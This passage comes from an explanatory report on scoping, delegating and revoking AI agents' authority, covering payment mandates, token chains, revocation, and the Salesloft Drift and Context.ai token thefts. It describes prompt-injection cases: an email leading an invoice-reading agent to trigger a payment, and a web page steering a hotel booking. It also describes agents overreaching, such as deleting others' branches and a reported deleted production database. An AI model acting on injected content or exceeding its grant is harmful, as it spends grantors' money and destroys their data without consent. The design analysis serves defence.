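The "exp" field contains the deadline, in seconds since the start of 1970. The "cnf" field ties the mandate to the agent's key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the matching private key. The numbers 4511 and 7011 are the card industry's category codes for airlines and hotels. AP2 can limit purchases to a list of named merchants but not to a type of merchant, so the entry with these codes is an invented extension. AP2 allows extensions, but this one would work only with a provider that had implemented it.

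The mandate takes effect as follows.

1. The agent's application passes the limits to a trusted surface, a screen controlled by ordinary software and not by a language model. The grantor reads them and approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandate.
2. The agent finds a flight for $380. The airline signs a description of the order, and the agent signs a closed payment mandate with the airline's name, the amount and the order's fingerprint.
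3. The credential provider checks the signatures and the limits. The payment is below $450, the total is below $600, and this is the first of two permitted payments to an airline or hotel. The provider releases a payment credential for this order.
4. The agent tries to book a room for $240. That would bring the total to $620, so the provider refuses. A room at $210 brings it to $590 and passes.

A limit on the total stops two $400 bookings from both passing, but the provider has to keep a running total. EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for payment cards, has proposed a shared service for this kind of information. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent that may spend $300 a month on groceries, whose fourth purchase could exceed the limit even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. Failed connections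 also complicate the count. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent whose request times out may already have bought the item, so trying again could buy a second one. They suggest reserving part of the limit before each purchase and giving every attempt at the same purchase the same identifier.

AP2 is still unclear about units and about reusing mandates. Its amount range is in cents, so 45000 means $450, but its sample budget appears to be in dollars. A provider that read the budget as cents would stop the agent at $6. One that read the range as dollars would allow single payments of up to $45,000, limited only by the budget. The recurrence limit is meant to let an agent use a mandate more than once, but the general rules forbid presenting another open mandate until the merchant or provider has rejected the previous one. A cautious developer would issue separate mandates, perhaps $380 for the flight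 and $220 for the hotel, but then money saved on the flight couldn't go towards a better room.

A larger gap is that the payment mandate doesn't fix the dates of travel. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that the checkout mandate can list acceptable items by their identifiers. But the grantor can't list flights before anyone has searched for them, so an agent could book the wrong week and still pass every payment check. Similarly, in Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent*, software enforces limits on the amount, payee and merchant, but a product's name, brand, colour and size are only informational.

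AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign in place of the grantor, if the parties checking the mandate trust that provider. The signing key in AP2's example is labeled "agent-provider-key-1". As with South and colleagues' delegation token, the provider's signature is weaker evidence than a signature from a key that only the grantor controls.

### Permission, request and approval

The mandate settles what the agent is permitted to do. What the grantor asked for is a separate matter, and so is what the grantor would approve if somebody asked. The token contains the permission and the instruction contains the request, but the grantor may not have thought about the approval at all until a case comes up. The trip offers examples of how they come apart:

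| The agent's action | Does the token permit it? | Did the grantor ask for it? | Would the grantor approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight for $380 on the right dates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flight for $380 in the wrong week | Yes | No | No |
| Flight for $380 leaving at 4 a.m. | Yes | Literally, yes | Perhaps not |
| Refundable room that brings the total to $603 | No | No | Probably |

The wrong week is overreach, which the token does not prevent. The $603 total is the opposite problem, because the limit blocks something the grantor would probably have wanted.

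A vague instruction makes the difference harder to see. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, and a shared project can accumulate dozens that nobody uses. The agent's token lets it delete any of them, because the hosting service has no permission scope that covers only old branches. The agent finds 40 branches that nobody has changed for 90 days. The work on 31 of them is already part of the main version, so deleting them loses little. The other nine contain work that exists nowhere else, and two of those belong to a colleague on leave.

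The instruction's wording covers all 40 branches. Most developers would readily approve deleting the 31 but would be furious if the agent deleted the colleague's two. Zhou and Zhang distinguish settling a choice within a grant from widening the grant. The agent can use information it finds to settle a choice, but not to widen the grant. The date of a branch's last change is good evidence that the branch is old, but not that the developer may throw away someone else's work. The agent should delete the 31 and ask about the other nine. Practitioners have reported similar cases of real overreach, discussed in the section on confirmation.

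An approach like PAUTH would at least require someone to define "old", perhaps as "merged and unchanged for 90 days". If the developer read that definition, they would notice the ambiguity before the agent deleted anything.

An agent can also exceed its task while using only the permissions its plan needs. To find the date of the meeting, it could search the mailbox for the invitation, or it could upload the whole mailbox to an outside service that summarises email. The second plan requires permission to upload, so a system that grants exactly what the plan needs would grant it. Zhou and Zhang argue that "least privilege", the security principle of giving a program only the authority it needs, has to begin with the choice of plan. The agent should look for a plan that does the job well enough within the existing grant, and ask for more authority only if there is none.

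This is good advice for a well-behaved agent, but a hijacked agent will choose the plan that suits the attacker. The mail provider therefore needs a limit it can enforce, such as releasing only messages from the meeting's organiser. Plans can also be hard to compare. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, one plan needs sensitive files on the user's machine and another sends data to an outside service, and neither is better under every policy.

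### Accounts and keys acquired on the way

An agent can gain authority that didn't exist when the grantor set the scope. For example, an agent booking a trip might open a loyalty account with the airline to get a lower fare. The purchase is within the spending limit and the account is free, but the grantor never mentioned opening one. The account comes with a password, may store the payment card, and will still exist after the trip.

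Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* that permission to acquire a resource does not include permission to use whatever arrives. In their main example, an agent may spend $20 on an isolated, read-only cloud computer. The order, price, payment and delivery are all correct, but the computer arrives with an administrator's credential and access to the outside network. A check of the transaction alone can't detect this, because a safe computer could have produced exactly the same records.

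A budget doesn't stop an agent from acquiring more than it is allowed. An agent limited to one helper program could sign up for four free ones under four names. Refunds don't solve the problem either, because a credential may keep working after its purchase is refunded.

Zhu and Wang propose a second decision after a resource is delivered and before the agent can use it. Once the agent's request has passed the usual checks and the provider has delivered the resource, software outside the agent holds it in quarantine. The software queries the provider to find out what the resource can actually do, then compares the answer with the grant and with everything else the agent already holds. The comparison with existing holdings matters because two harmless permissions can be dangerous together, such as reading confidential files and publishing to the web. If the resource passes, the agent receives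 a handle, a reference through which it can request actions, but never the credential itself. The software also checks each action the agent later requests.

In tests of the rules, the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang also connected it to Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. Both harmless cases ran, and none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorised start. The designers registered these small sets of cases themselves, so the results mainly confirm that the design works as intended in situations they foresaw.

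The scheme also relies on every new resource passing through the quarantine and on providers accurately reporting what they delivered. An agent that opens an airline account through an ordinary web browser meets neither condition, because it sees the password as it types it. A simpler rule would serve most households: the agent may not open accounts or create keys unless the grant expressly allows it. This follows the law on powers of attorney, under which a general grant does not cover gifts or changes of beneficiary.

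### What a narrow scope costs

Every limit can also stop legitimate work. Suppose a task takes 20 operations, and each has an independent 3% chance of needing something the grant doesn't cover. The chance of at least one interruption is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. With 40 operations, it is about 70%. Even if the grantor's foresight improves enough to cut the chance per operation to 1%, about 18% of 20-operation tasks will still be interrupted.

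The timing of interruptions matters as much as their frequency. The grantor loses only a minute if a limit stops a fare search, but has a flight and no room if it stops the hotel booking after the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket. An agent should check its whole plan against the scope before taking the first step it can't undo. Here, it should also reserve a refundable room before buying the flight.

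Some spending limits are guesses, since a hotel may add a local tax on arrival or an airline may charge in euros. People also tend to choose round numbers, and a grantor who writes $600 may not mind paying $603. A better limit is the amount at which the grantor would want to hear about the purchase, which may be well above the expected price. If a purchase would exceed that limit, the service should ask the grantor rather than end the task. However, Sharma and colleagues warn that people who tire of too many such questions may approve everything automatically.

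The agent's scope should be narrowest where a mistake would be serious or permanent. Payments, deletions and outgoing messages need tight limits, while fare searches need few. Reading email is harder to limit this way. Nobody can undo a disclosure, which calls for tight limits, but the agent has to read some email before anyone knows what the task requires.

Zhou and Zhang suggest staged authorisation for such cases. The grantor first allows limited exploration, then considers any wider request once the agent has a plan. For the trip, the first grant would let the agent find the invitation, check the calendar and search fares, but not pay or send mail. The agent would then propose a specific flight and hotel, and the grantor would sign mandates for them. This would also close AP2's gap over dates, because the checkout mandate could identify the flight.

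The drawback is that the grantor must be available twice. A malicious email could still influence which hotel the agent proposes, or get it to leak a private detail in a search query, but it couldn't make the agent spend the money. The added protection seems worth the inconvenience for most planned purchases. The arrangement works badly when the airline cancels the flight at 5 a.m. and the grantor is asleep, unless the grantor has already signed a springing grant for rebooking, with its own spending limit.

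## Passing authority on to other agents

An agent that books a trip may hand part of the work to other agents, such as one that specialises in hotels. If it also passes on some of its authority, this is called sub-delegation. Developers like it because several agents can search at once. It can also be safer, since an agent that only books rooms does not need to read the grantor's mail.

Information can get lost when one agent passes a task to another. Suppose a user asks an AI travel agent for a trip under $600 and adds, "Don't book anything non-refundable without asking me." The travel agent then tells the hotel agent, "Book a room near the conference centre for under $400." The hotel agent treats this as the user's own request and can't know that a condition is missing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the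 first agent's summary drops context and the second agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The hotel therefore can't tell who started the chain or why. A token's "act" field can list earlier agents, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several delegations.

Passing on the work can also require a permission that the first agent lacks. Zhou and Zhang point out that access to a document does not necessarily include authority to send it to others. A travel agent allowed to read the invitation may therefore have no right to forward it to another company's hotel agent.

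### A subset at every link

Attenuation is the rule that the authority of each link in a chain must be a subset of the authority of the link before. It can stay the same or shrink but never grow. Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, a draft submitted to the IETF, turns the rule into a test that software can run. A new token passes only if it meets four conditions:

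- The parent token covers every action that the new one permits.
- The new token repeats every limit in the parent, at the same value or a stricter one. A missing limit would mean no limit, so the token fails.
- It expires no later than the parent.
- It doesn't allow a longer chain than the parent does.

For the trip, suppose the flight costs $200, which leaves $400 for the hotel. The chain might look like this:

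| Link | Permitted action | Spending limit | Expiry | Further links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grantor to travel agent | Book flights and hotels | $600 | 6 p.m. | 2 |
| Travel agent to hotel agent | Book hotels | $400 | 5 p.m. | 1 |
| Hotel agent to booking agent | Book at one named hotel | $250 | 4:30 p.m. | 0 |

The booking agent can take a room at $240 but not one at $260, although the grantor allowed $600. The hotel's software has to compare every link with the one before it, not just the last with the first. If the hotel agent had received only $250 and issued a token for $350, the token would still be below the grantor's $600, but the hotel agent would have passed on $100 more spending authority than it had.

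### Valid limits, wrong total

Suppose the hotel agent starts two booking agents, one for each of two hotels, and gives each a $250 limit. Each books a $240 room. Together they have spent $480 from a $400 budget, even though every token in the chain granted a valid subset of its parent's authority.

*Global Coherence* (2026) proves the general point that agents can't protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. With $10 available, two agents can each validly spend $6. Having them check each other's work doesn't help, because neither can see the total. The problem is worse if the parents keep their own authority, as Asor's tokens allow. If each of the four agents in the example made one purchase at its full limit, they would spend $1,500 ($600 + $400 + $250 + $250) under a $600 grant.

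One solution is a shared ledger, a running total like the one AP2's credential provider keeps, but covering every agent on the trip. In *Bounded Agents*, software outside the agents also counts irreversible actions and delegations across a session. The ledger has to handle requests one at a time. Otherwise, if two agents ask at the same moment and both checks find $400 available, both purchases go through, even if they total more than $400.

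The other solution is to divide the money in advance, with $200 for each booking agent. This needs no ledger, but neither agent could then book the $240 room, even if the other had spent nothing. A helper's allowance must also come out of the parent's budget, as it does in *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could have increased its own budget by giving a helper an allowance of minus $100. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, uses the programming language Rust to prevent double spending. The compiler rejects a program in which parent and child could both spend the same allowance.

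Refunding a helper agent's allowance can let the same money be spent twice. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a controller that loses contact with a helper, assumes it has failed and refunds its allowance to the parent agent. The helper's purchase then completes late, when the parent may already have spent the refund. Waiting longer before the refund doesn't make it safe. The controller has to check with the seller whether the purchase went through, or treat the money as spent.

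Information also adds up across agents. One agent may have the grantor's travel dates and another the home address, and the two facts together reveal when the house will be empty. Surapani and colleagues count limits on such combinations among the main unsolved problems, and it is hard to see what a ledger would record to track them.

### The confused deputy

In 1988 the computer scientist Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form a computer can run. It had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could choose a file for its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler used its own permission to overwrite the billing records, which the user had no permission to change.

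Hardy called this a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that someone else leads to use that authority for their own purpose. The compiler served two parties and could not determine whose authority it was using for each file.

Surapani and colleagues describe a version with agents. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its task was only to read. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The bank can establish which agent requested the payment, but not that a stranger's email caused it. Unlike Hardy's compiler, these agents received the attacker's request as ordinary content, and two models contributed to the decision to obey it.

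The classic remedy is to require whoever names an object to also supply the authority to use it. Hardy's user would have had to give the compiler permission to write to the billing file, which the user didn't have. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026), another IETF draft, applies this to agents. The finance agent would have no standing authority to pay and would act only under the token that came with each request. An agent with permission only to read invoices couldn't create a token for payments.

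This is an improvement, but it depends on companies giving up the convenience of a finance agent with its own permanent credential. Niyikiza also concedes that an attacker can still steer an agent within its token's scope. If the travel agent may book any hotel for up to $400, a malicious web page could make it book the attacker's hotel at $390.

### What the technical proposals prove

Niyikiza's and Asor's tokens are capability tokens, which holders can narrow without contacting the issuer. An earlier kind, the macaroon, dates from 2014. Asor objects that a service needs the issuer's secret key to check a macaroon, so any hotel that can check macaroons could also forge them. The newer drafts use public-key signatures instead.

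1. The issuer signs a root token that contains the travel agent's public key.
2. The travel agent writes a narrower token with the hotel agent's public key and a fingerprint of the root token, then signs it.
3. The hotel agent does the same for the booking agent.
4. The booking agent sends the hotel all three tokens, with a fresh signature over the details of this booking.
5. The hotel's software checks the signatures, the fingerprints and the subset rule at each link. It then compares the booking with the limits in the last token.

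The fingerprints matter if the travel agent is also arranging a colleague's trip with similar limits. Without them, somebody could attach the hotel agent's token to the colleague's grant, and the booking would appear to belong to the wrong trip.

A valid chain proves that no agent passed on more authority than it received, but not that any agent chose sensibly. A hijacked travel agent could issue a token that is valid only at the attacker's hotel, and the chain would still be valid because the token only narrows the agent's authority. The tokens also don't limit how many times an agent makes a permitted call, and somebody still has to choose the restrictions. *CAPMAS* (2026), which uses macaroons between agents, concludes that no finite list of permissions can capture everything people might ask for, so it searches such a list for the entries closest to the request.

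*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, describes a way to record which agents took part in a delegation. The authorisation server adds each agent to a list when that agent exchanges its token for the next one. In the "declared" version, everybody else has to trust the server's list. In the "verified" version, each agent also signs its own step, and each record depends on the one before, so removing or reordering agents later is much easier to detect.

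The draft also lets the server choose whether to show each recipient the whole chain, selected parts of it, or only the latest agent. A hotel, for example, has to know who is booking but should not learn which other companies helped to plan the trip. If the grantor later disputes the charge, an investigator can recover the full chain, as long as the server has kept its records.

A request can be bad even when its list of agents is accurate, and Prasad and colleagues don't claim to prevent every confused deputy. They also don't provide a standard method for combining branches, so the two booking agents in the earlier example would each have a faultless chain that doesn't show the other's $240 room.

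Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, replace the chain of tokens with a live map of relationships. Their authorisation service, designed at Huawei, lets an agent open a folder only if, at that moment, a person may open the folder, an unbroken series of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent, and the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation that the folder belongs to. They prove that an agent can't get access any other way. The proof relies on treating people and agents as separate types, so an agent can never qualify through the rules written for people. In their largest tests, with 1,000 or more simulated users, the median check took under 7 milliseconds.

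In one example, an agent that reads design documents finds an attacker's instruction to push code to production. The agent can't obey because it only has permission to read. But a planning agent, which sees whatever the reading agent reports, could still authorise a coding agent to push the code, so the attacker has to deceive the planner instead.

The guarantee also has a gap, because it requires only that some person has access to the folder, not that this person set the current task. If Alice and Bob both delegate to the same agent, Bob might ask it for a folder that only Alice may open, and the request could satisfy all three conditions. The agent would then be a confused deputy, even though its permission was formally correct. Giving each person a separate agent identity would prevent this. Ibrahim and Li also leave a general treatment of attenuation to future work, so their proof shows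 that authority began with a person but not that it shrank at each step.

| Proposal | What it proves | What it leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing tokens (Niyikiza, Asor) | Each link is a subset of the one before | The issuer, each agent's choice of limits, shared totals |
| Verified actor chains (Prasad and colleagues) | Which agents signed each step, and in what order | The request's content, links between branches, record-keeping |
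| Relationship map (Ibrahim and Li) | Access traces back to a person who has it | The central service, interception of every action, the narrowing of scope |

The first two work well together because one limits authority and the other records who used it. A company could use the third for its own files, but it requires a central service that all the agents can reach and trust, and an airline and a hotel are unlikely to share one. None of the three passes the grantor's purpose on to the last agent in the chain.

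### A delegate may not delegate

Under an old legal maxim, *delegatus non potest delegare*, a delegate may not delegate. A grantor chooses a human agent for that person's judgement and honesty, which a stranger may lack. The maxim is only a default, so the grantor can expressly permit sub-delegation, or a court can infer permission from the custom of a trade, the nature of the task or an unforeseen emergency. A human agent may also leave mechanical tasks, such as posting a letter, to others.

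In *De Bussche v Alt* (1878), a shipowner hired a firm in China to sell a ship for at least $90,000. With the owner's consent, the firm appointed Alt, a merchant in Japan, to find a buyer. Alt bought the ship himself for $90,000 and resold it for $160,000. No token check would have caught him, because he had respected the price limit, but the English Court of Appeal made him hand over the profit because he owed the owner duties of his own. An AI agent in his place would owe the owner no such duties. As a further safeguard, American agency law generally keeps a human agent who appoints another responsible to the grantor for the second agent's actions.

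Contract law has the opposite default. A builder can normally use subcontractors unless the customer has a real interest in the builder doing the work personally. Ibrahim and Li base their definition of delegation on contract law and make limits on further delegation optional. But a hotel agent can spend the grantor's money, while a bricklaying subcontractor usually can't bind the customer to new contracts. This makes agency law the closer comparison and favours "no sub-delegation unless granted".

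The number of agents that one grant could reach is another reason for a stricter default. Asor suggests a maximum chain of about five tokens but sets no limit on how many helpers each agent may have. If every agent before the last level appointed three others, one grant would reach 121 agents (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81). *AgentCap* (2026) adopts the stricter default, letting an agent pass on authority only if an explicit rule allows its type to delegate to the recipient's type, and only to a set depth.

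Agents divide up work all the time, and grantors would soon tire of approving every helper. Much of this work needs no authority, so an agent shouldn't have to ask before using a helper that compares public hotel prices. The grantor can approve the rest in advance, for example by allowing one hotel agent to spend up to $400 but not to delegate further. The provider of the first agent should remain answerable for the second, as a human agent would be for a helper they appointed.

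A harder objection is that nobody can fully enforce the ban. An agent that may not give a helper its own token can still take instructions from the helper and make the calls itself. The hotel would see only the first agent, and the record would not show the helper. A strict default could therefore hide sub-delegation instead of preventing it. This is a good reason to make permission easy to obtain. It should still not be automatic, because an agent that relays instructions is bound by its own limits and its provider can't blame an unknown third party. The default should be strict wherever a second agent would receive money, private data or the power to make commitments for the grantor.

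## Ending authority by expiry and revocation

A grant can end by expiry, when it reaches a limit set in advance, or by revocation, when the grantor or another entitled person withdraws it. Expiry needs no further action, so it works even if the grantor has forgotten the grant. Revocation can deal with unforeseen events, but somebody has to notice the event, decide to act and notify every service that accepts the grant.

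Other interventions do less than revocation. Suppose the traveller finds out that the agent has booked the wrong week. Closing the program stops the agent but leaves its tokens valid. Suspending the grant makes services refuse the agent's requests until the traveller lifts the suspension, which is useful when a suspicion may be wrong. After a revocation, the agent needs a new grant before it can act again. None of these steps cancels the flight. Cancelling it depends on the airline's refund rules, and the agent may need some of its authority to request the refund. Unless the traveller suspects that somebody has hijacked the agent, it makes sense to suspend its power to pay and leave it able to cancel bookings.

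### Clock, count and task

Most tokens expire at a set time, which is the easiest limit to enforce because a service only has to check the clock. This suits work of predictable length. For other work, as Surapani and colleagues point out, a token may last longer than the task or expire halfway through it. If it expires too early, the agent has to ask again, and the new request may omit the original purpose. A grantor who allowed "read mail" at noon so that the agent could find an invitation may see the same two words at one o'clock, with no indication of what the agent still needs.

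A limit on the number of uses protects better against fast agents than an expiry time does. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), a paper on revoking agents' credentials, calculates that a compromised system making 10,000 calls a second could make 600,000 before a 60-second token ran out. A limit of 50 uses would stop it after 50 calls, whatever its speed. Use limits suit purchases, since the traveller knows the trip needs two bookings, but not fare searches, which nobody can count in advance. They also don't limit the harm that one call can do. The paper cites a coding agent on the platform Replit that deleted a production database, which is a poor example because deleting a database can take a single command.

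Expiry at the end of the task comes closest to what most grantors intend, but the service needs a way to determine that the task is over. If it relies on the agent to report this, a hijacked agent can keep its authority by never reporting it. An outside event, such as an airline's confirmation of a booking, is more reliable. A time limit can end the authority if that event never happens.

The trip needs all three kinds of limit. Access to the mailbox could end when the agent finds the invitation, or after 30 minutes if it doesn't. The authority to pay could cover two purchases before 6 p.m. The power to rebook a cancelled flight should last until the traveller is home. A single time limit would either end the rebooking power too soon or leave the mailbox open for weeks.

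### Why revocation takes time

How soon a revocation takes effect depends on how a service checks tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), a standard also known as RFC 7009, describes two designs. A self-contained token includes everything the service needs to decide on a request. A reference token points to a record on the authorisation server that the service has to look up each time. If the grantor revokes a reference token, the next lookup fails. Revocation doesn't change a self-contained token, so a mail service that never checks back with the issuer will accept it until it expires.

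Suppose an agent makes 20 calls a minute with a self-contained token that lasts 60 minutes. If the grantor revokes the grant just after the server issues the token, the agent can make another 1,200 calls. If the revocation comes at a random moment, the token has 30 minutes left on average, enough for 600 calls. A 5-minute token cuts these figures to 100 and 50.

| Design | Most calls after revocation | Average | Authorisation server's work in eight hours |
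|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token | 1,200 | 600 | 8 tokens |
| 5-minute token | 100 | 50 | 96 tokens |
| Check on every call | Almost none | Almost none | 9,600 checks |

These figures assume that the authorisation server receives the revocation immediately. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026), a proposal for revocation among cooperating agents, adds together the token's lifetime and the delay in spreading the revocation. With a 2-minute delay, the 5-minute token would allow up to 140 calls.

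Tokens with shorter lifetimes must be renewed more often, which adds traffic and delay. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests 5-minute tokens but acknowledges that renewing them slows transactions. Shorter lifetimes also make agents more dependent on the authorisation server. If the server fails for ten minutes, every agent with a 5-minute token has to stop, perhaps after buying a flight but before booking a hotel room. With 60-minute tokens, about five in six agents would not need a new token during the failure.

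Services could accept self-contained tokens for fare searches, because even fifty more searches after revocation do little damage. They could check with the issuer before a payment, a deletion or an outgoing message, since a single bank transfer can do a great deal of damage. An agent booking a trip might make hundreds of calls but only two payments, so the extra checks would add very little overhead.

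Whether a bank can check that authority is still valid also affects who should bear a loss. The law protects a bank that honours a power of attorney without knowing it has ended, partly because the grantor is best placed to tell the bank. With tokens, the grantor can do nothing more once the authorisation server has recorded the revocation, and only the bank can shorten the remaining delay. If the bank could have checked before paying and chose not to, it seems fairer for the bank to bear the loss.

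### Refresh tokens and shared signals

Revoking a refresh token is more important than revoking an access token, because a refresh token can be used to get new access tokens, often long after the task is over. RFC 7009 requires servers that follow it to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends this for access tokens. A server that supports both should revoke the access tokens along with the refresh token. Otherwise, the agent can continue until its current access token expires.

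The standard's revocation request comes from the application, and the server rejects it if the token belongs to a different application. This works well when a user logs out or uninstalls a program. It doesn't help a grantor who no longer trusts the application. That grantor must instead find the mail provider's list of connected applications and remove the application there.

An application can also receive misleading confirmation that an access token has been revoked. According to its documentation, AuthHero, an open-source authorisation server, answers a revocation request for an access token with a success code but doesn't look the token up, so the token remains valid until it expires. The application could then tell the grantor that the agent's access has ended when it has not. RFC 7009 has an error code for servers that can't revoke access tokens, which would be more accurate.

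An issuer can also notify services of a revocation instead of waiting for them to ask. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved three standards for this in September 2025. The Shared Signals Framework provides the channel for messages, CAEP defines messages about changes to a session, such as its revocation, and RISC defines messages about changes to an account, such as a stolen password. Previously, a service that relied on another company's login had no standard way to learn what happened after the login, although sessions often last for days or weeks. The OpenID Foundation wrote CAEP for "human or robotic users", so it can apply to agents.

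A revocation message from the issuer could let a service stop accepting a 60-minute token within seconds. But this works only if the issuer and the service have already connected their systems, and an agent that finds a small hotel's website in the middle of a task can't assume they have.

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), an IETF draft, proposed that a company's security software or outside login provider could instruct an authorisation server to revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new login. This would be useful in an emergency, such as the theft of a laptop, but like changing a password, it would also cut off every other application the person uses. The February version of the draft was due to expire on 29 August.

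### Cutting one link in a chain

If the travel agent in the earlier chain withdraws its delegation, the hotel agent and the booking agent should both lose their authority, while the travel agent keeps its own. To enforce this, the hotel's software has to check that every token in the chain is still valid. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* suggests that each token include a reference to its parent token, so that the software can follow the chain upwards. Each token adds to the delay, so if one check takes 50 milliseconds, checking a chain of five takes 250 milliseconds.

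Revocation is harder still when agents narrow tokens without contacting the issuer, as in Niyikiza's and Asor's proposals. The issuer may not know that the booking agent's token exists, so it can't warn services about it. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* quotes the OpenID Foundation's description of revocation in such chains as "largely unsolved".

More than one agent can delegate to the same agent. For example, the traveller's agent and an employer's events agent might both use one hotel agent, which passes payments to a payment agent. If the traveller's agent withdraws its delegation, a system that cancels all authority downstream will also interrupt the employer's bookings. Liu and colleagues call this over-revocation. Under-revocation is the opposite mistake, in which an agent keeps authority it should have lost. This can happen if the payment agent belongs to another company and the system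 searches only its own company's records.

VERA's rule is that an agent keeps its authority as long as at least one valid path leads to it from a root, a party whose authority the services already accept. If G is the whole network of delegations and e is the one withdrawn, the agents that lose their authority are

T(e, G) = reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e})

Here, reach(G) is the set of agents reachable by some path from a root, and ∖ means "without". In the example, the hotel agent and the payment agent keep their authority because a path through the employer's agent still reaches them. Both would lose it without the employer's delegation.

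A system must calculate the effects of simultaneous revocations together. If the traveller's agent and the employer's agent both withdraw authority, the hotel agent has no path left. Either withdrawal alone would leave the other path in place, so a system that calculated them separately and combined the results would leave the hotel agent authorised. Separate calculation missed at least one agent in about 21% of nearly 40,000 simulated sets of revocations.

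Services can check whether an agent still has authority by using signed records, without consulting a central registry. The company behind each agent also signs a list of the delegations the agent has accepted. This prevents anyone from hiding a remaining valid chain of delegation to make the agent appear to have lost its authority.

Liu and colleagues tested VERA on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and found an agent with more than one parent in 13 of them. They then replayed 320 withdrawals that left a shared agent with another path. VERA preserved the agent in all 320, while cancelling everything below the cut revoked it every time. Searching only one company's records missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed a company boundary. These uniform results follow largely from how the rules are defined. The tests are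 more useful for showing that shared agents arise in working software, but they don't establish how common such agents are in business, because the researchers designed the workflows themselves.

VERA's rule suits the end of a relationship better than a security emergency. If someone has hijacked the hotel agent, it shouldn't keep its authority just because the employer still trusts it, so somebody has to revoke the agent itself. The surviving path may also have different limits. If the traveller allowed $400 and the employer $250, then once the traveller's delegation ends, the hotel agent should be able to spend only the employer's $250, on the employer's bookings. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a different rule is needed when authority varies by path. They also leave the delivery of revocations to other systems, so a service that hasn't received the revocation will still accept the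 old authority.

Revocation may not stop or undo work an agent has already begun. Zhou and Zhang give the examples of a message still in a queue when the grantor withdraws approval and a saved copy of a document that remains after the agent loses access to the original. The mail service can stop the message by checking the agent's authority again just before sending it, but revocation can't recall the copy.

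### Two thefts of standing access

Salesloft, a sales software company, makes Drift, a chat agent that many businesses put on their websites. Customers had given Drift lasting access to their Salesforce accounts, which held their own customer records, and sometimes to their email. According to the law firm McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, intruders entered Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the OAuth tokens that granted this access.

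*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the theft, reports that the thieves used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. Because the tokens were valid, the thieves didn't have to deceive the chat agent or exploit a flaw in Salesforce. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. The thieves had also used Drift's email tokens on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. Google confirmed this on 28 August and revoked those tokens. It told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

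Salesloft failed to keep the tokens safe. The access then lasted long enough for the thieves to take their time, and nobody revoked it until twelve days after the first known misuse. Over twelve days, it makes little difference whether an access token lasts 5 minutes or 60, particularly if thieves can use the refresh tokens to get new ones. A short-lived token limits the damage only if somebody notices the theft or the whole grant expires.

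Revoking Drift's tokens also didn't disable the other credentials the thieves had found with them. The thieves searched the exported data for passwords and keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud, and the owners had to replace each one. In its notice of 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the old tokens, but according to Krebs on Security (2025) the notice didn't mention the theft. Customers who followed it therefore had no reason to start replacing passwords.

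In June 2025 Context.ai released an office suite whose agents could act in users' other applications. In March 2026 the company found an intruder in its cloud servers, shut them down and retired the product. Its *Security Update* (2026), dated 19 April, announced that the intruder had probably also stolen users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. The intruder appeared to have used one of these tokens to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, a company that hosts websites. Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

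According to Vercel (2026), the intruder then took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached Vercel's internal systems. The intruder read settings that customers had not marked as sensitive, which can include passwords and keys. Vercel finished dealing with the incident on 16 October.

The consent step failed first, because Vercel's settings apparently let one employee give an outside tool broad access to company data. Context.ai then closed its servers without realising that the intruder had probably taken tokens, which the shutdown did not cancel. Neither company says when the intruder first used the token, so it is unclear whether revoking every token in March would have prevented the break-in. Vercel similarly warned its own customers that deleting a project doesn't make the passwords stored in it safe, and that they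 had to replace those first.

### Grants that people forget

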